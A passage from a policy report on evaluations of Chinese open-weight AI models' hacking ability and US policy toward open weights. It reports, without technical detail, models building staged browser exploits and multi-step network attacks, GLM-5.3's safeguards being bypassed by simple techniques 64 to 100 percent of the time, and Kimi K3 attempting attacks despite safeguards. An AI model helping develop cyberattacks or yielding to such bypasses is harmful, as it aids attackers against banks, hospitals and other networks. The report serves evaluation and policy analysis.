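One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack in stages, the last of which was running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the most capable models reached in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

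In the other test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected systems than to a well-run bank.

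The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. An attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses, and a ranking by capability alone would not show this.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that it worried Z.ai itself. On 14 August the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September and ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

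*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders five months earlier. Both models could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but none worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help develop attacks.

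CAISI's work covers much of NTIA's first step. It compares new open models with closed ones and, for Kimi K3, with an earlier open model. These are two of the three baselines in NTIA's definition of marginal risk. The Kimi K3 tests did not include the third, which is other technology such as conventional hacking tools. They also measured what the model could do alone, not how much more a person could do with its help.

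The social indicators NTIA suggested, such as the number of users, may be hard to collect. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is difficult to track.

### The gap between open and closed models

NTIA wanted officials to measure how far open models trailed closed ones. In 2024, commenters' estimates of this lag ranged from six months to a year and a half. Several groups measured it in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an index that combines many capability tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, uses a version limited to cybersecurity. Britain's AISI used its own hacking tests. For CAISI, the table counts the months between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the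 closed model it resembled.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Britain's AISI | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

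The chairmen of the two House committees wrote that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. They pointed to GLM-5.3, which had matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks after about five months. Barry estimates a slightly longer gap for the same model, perhaps because his index covers more than building cyberattacks.

The difference matters little for policy, because the government has so far needed most of either period just to write its rules. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models in June, and officials presented the detailed framework to companies on 4 August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days later.

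### A threshold that exempts open models

That framework comes closest to setting an official threshold. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that American developers of closed models would submit a model for testing before release if benchmarks showed state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open-weight models are exempt. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the June order gave the government no authority to block a launch.

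The exemption is partly consistent with NTIA's advice to use tests of closed models as an early warning. But such tests give no warning if an American company publishes the weights of a frontier model, which is when a mistake is hardest to correct.

The "state-of-the-art" standard also changes as models improve, unlike the thresholds NTIA had in mind. A model that qualifies today will stop qualifying once a better one appears, although it will be no less dangerous. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and the White House to disagree about which models qualify.

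Outsiders cannot check the details of the White House testing framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. CAISI's public summaries on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 rank the models against others but do not specify what score would justify a restriction.

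### What the government has acted on

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its reporting requirement for models trained with the most computing power. Those reports could have supplied evidence for monitoring. The revocation did not lift any restriction on open weights.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, treated open weights mainly as an opportunity. It left developers to choose between open and closed release and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they might become global standards. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models, including foreign ones, for security risks. ARI had asked for evaluations of foreign models four months earlier. The plan kept NTIA's support for openness and some of the evidence-gathering NTIA had recommended, but set no conditions under which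 that support would end.

On 12 June 2026, the government restricted a closed model through an export-control order against Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Alert* called the order the most aggressive intervention to date. The security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who had helped design export-control policy, both objected that restricting American models does not slow proliferation if the government has no plan for comparable open models from abroad. NTIA had made a similar argument against restricting open weights.

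The administration was more cautious towards Chinese developers. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which limits what American companies may export to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). American companies also accuse Chinese ones of large-scale distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, without permission. Some people expected listings over this that autumn, but none had followed by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

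A listing would have had limited effect on open weights, because the list does not stop anyone from downloading a model. Z.ai was already listed when it released GLM-5.3.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that blocks Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) announced. The rule may make future Chinese models harder to train, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

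### The dispute over Chinese models

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter defending open weights. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI, which had warned NTIA in 2024 about losing the ability to cut off hackers, but not Anthropic.

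The signatories admitted that open weights carry risks. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and no "premature restrictions". This standard requires more evidence of harm than NTIA's, which called for officials to prepare for risks before any harm occurred.

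The argument about defenders has some support. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since a large technology company can use a new model in its defences much sooner than a hospital can.

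The House committees published their report on Chinese models on 20 November. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). They also wanted the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to build an American open-weight alternative. A bill with similar aims, which Congress advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

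The committees and the companies therefore agree that the United States should publish more model weights of its own. The committees object to some models because of who made them, and they worry about Americans coming to depend on them. NTIA was more concerned with what someone could do with a model, whoever made it. A procurement ban protects federal agencies from using a model with hidden flaws, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model and using it to attack them.

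In the committees' own example, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. American procurement rules would not have prevented the attack. Whether the attack counts as marginal risk depends on how far the attacker would have got with a closed model or older tools.
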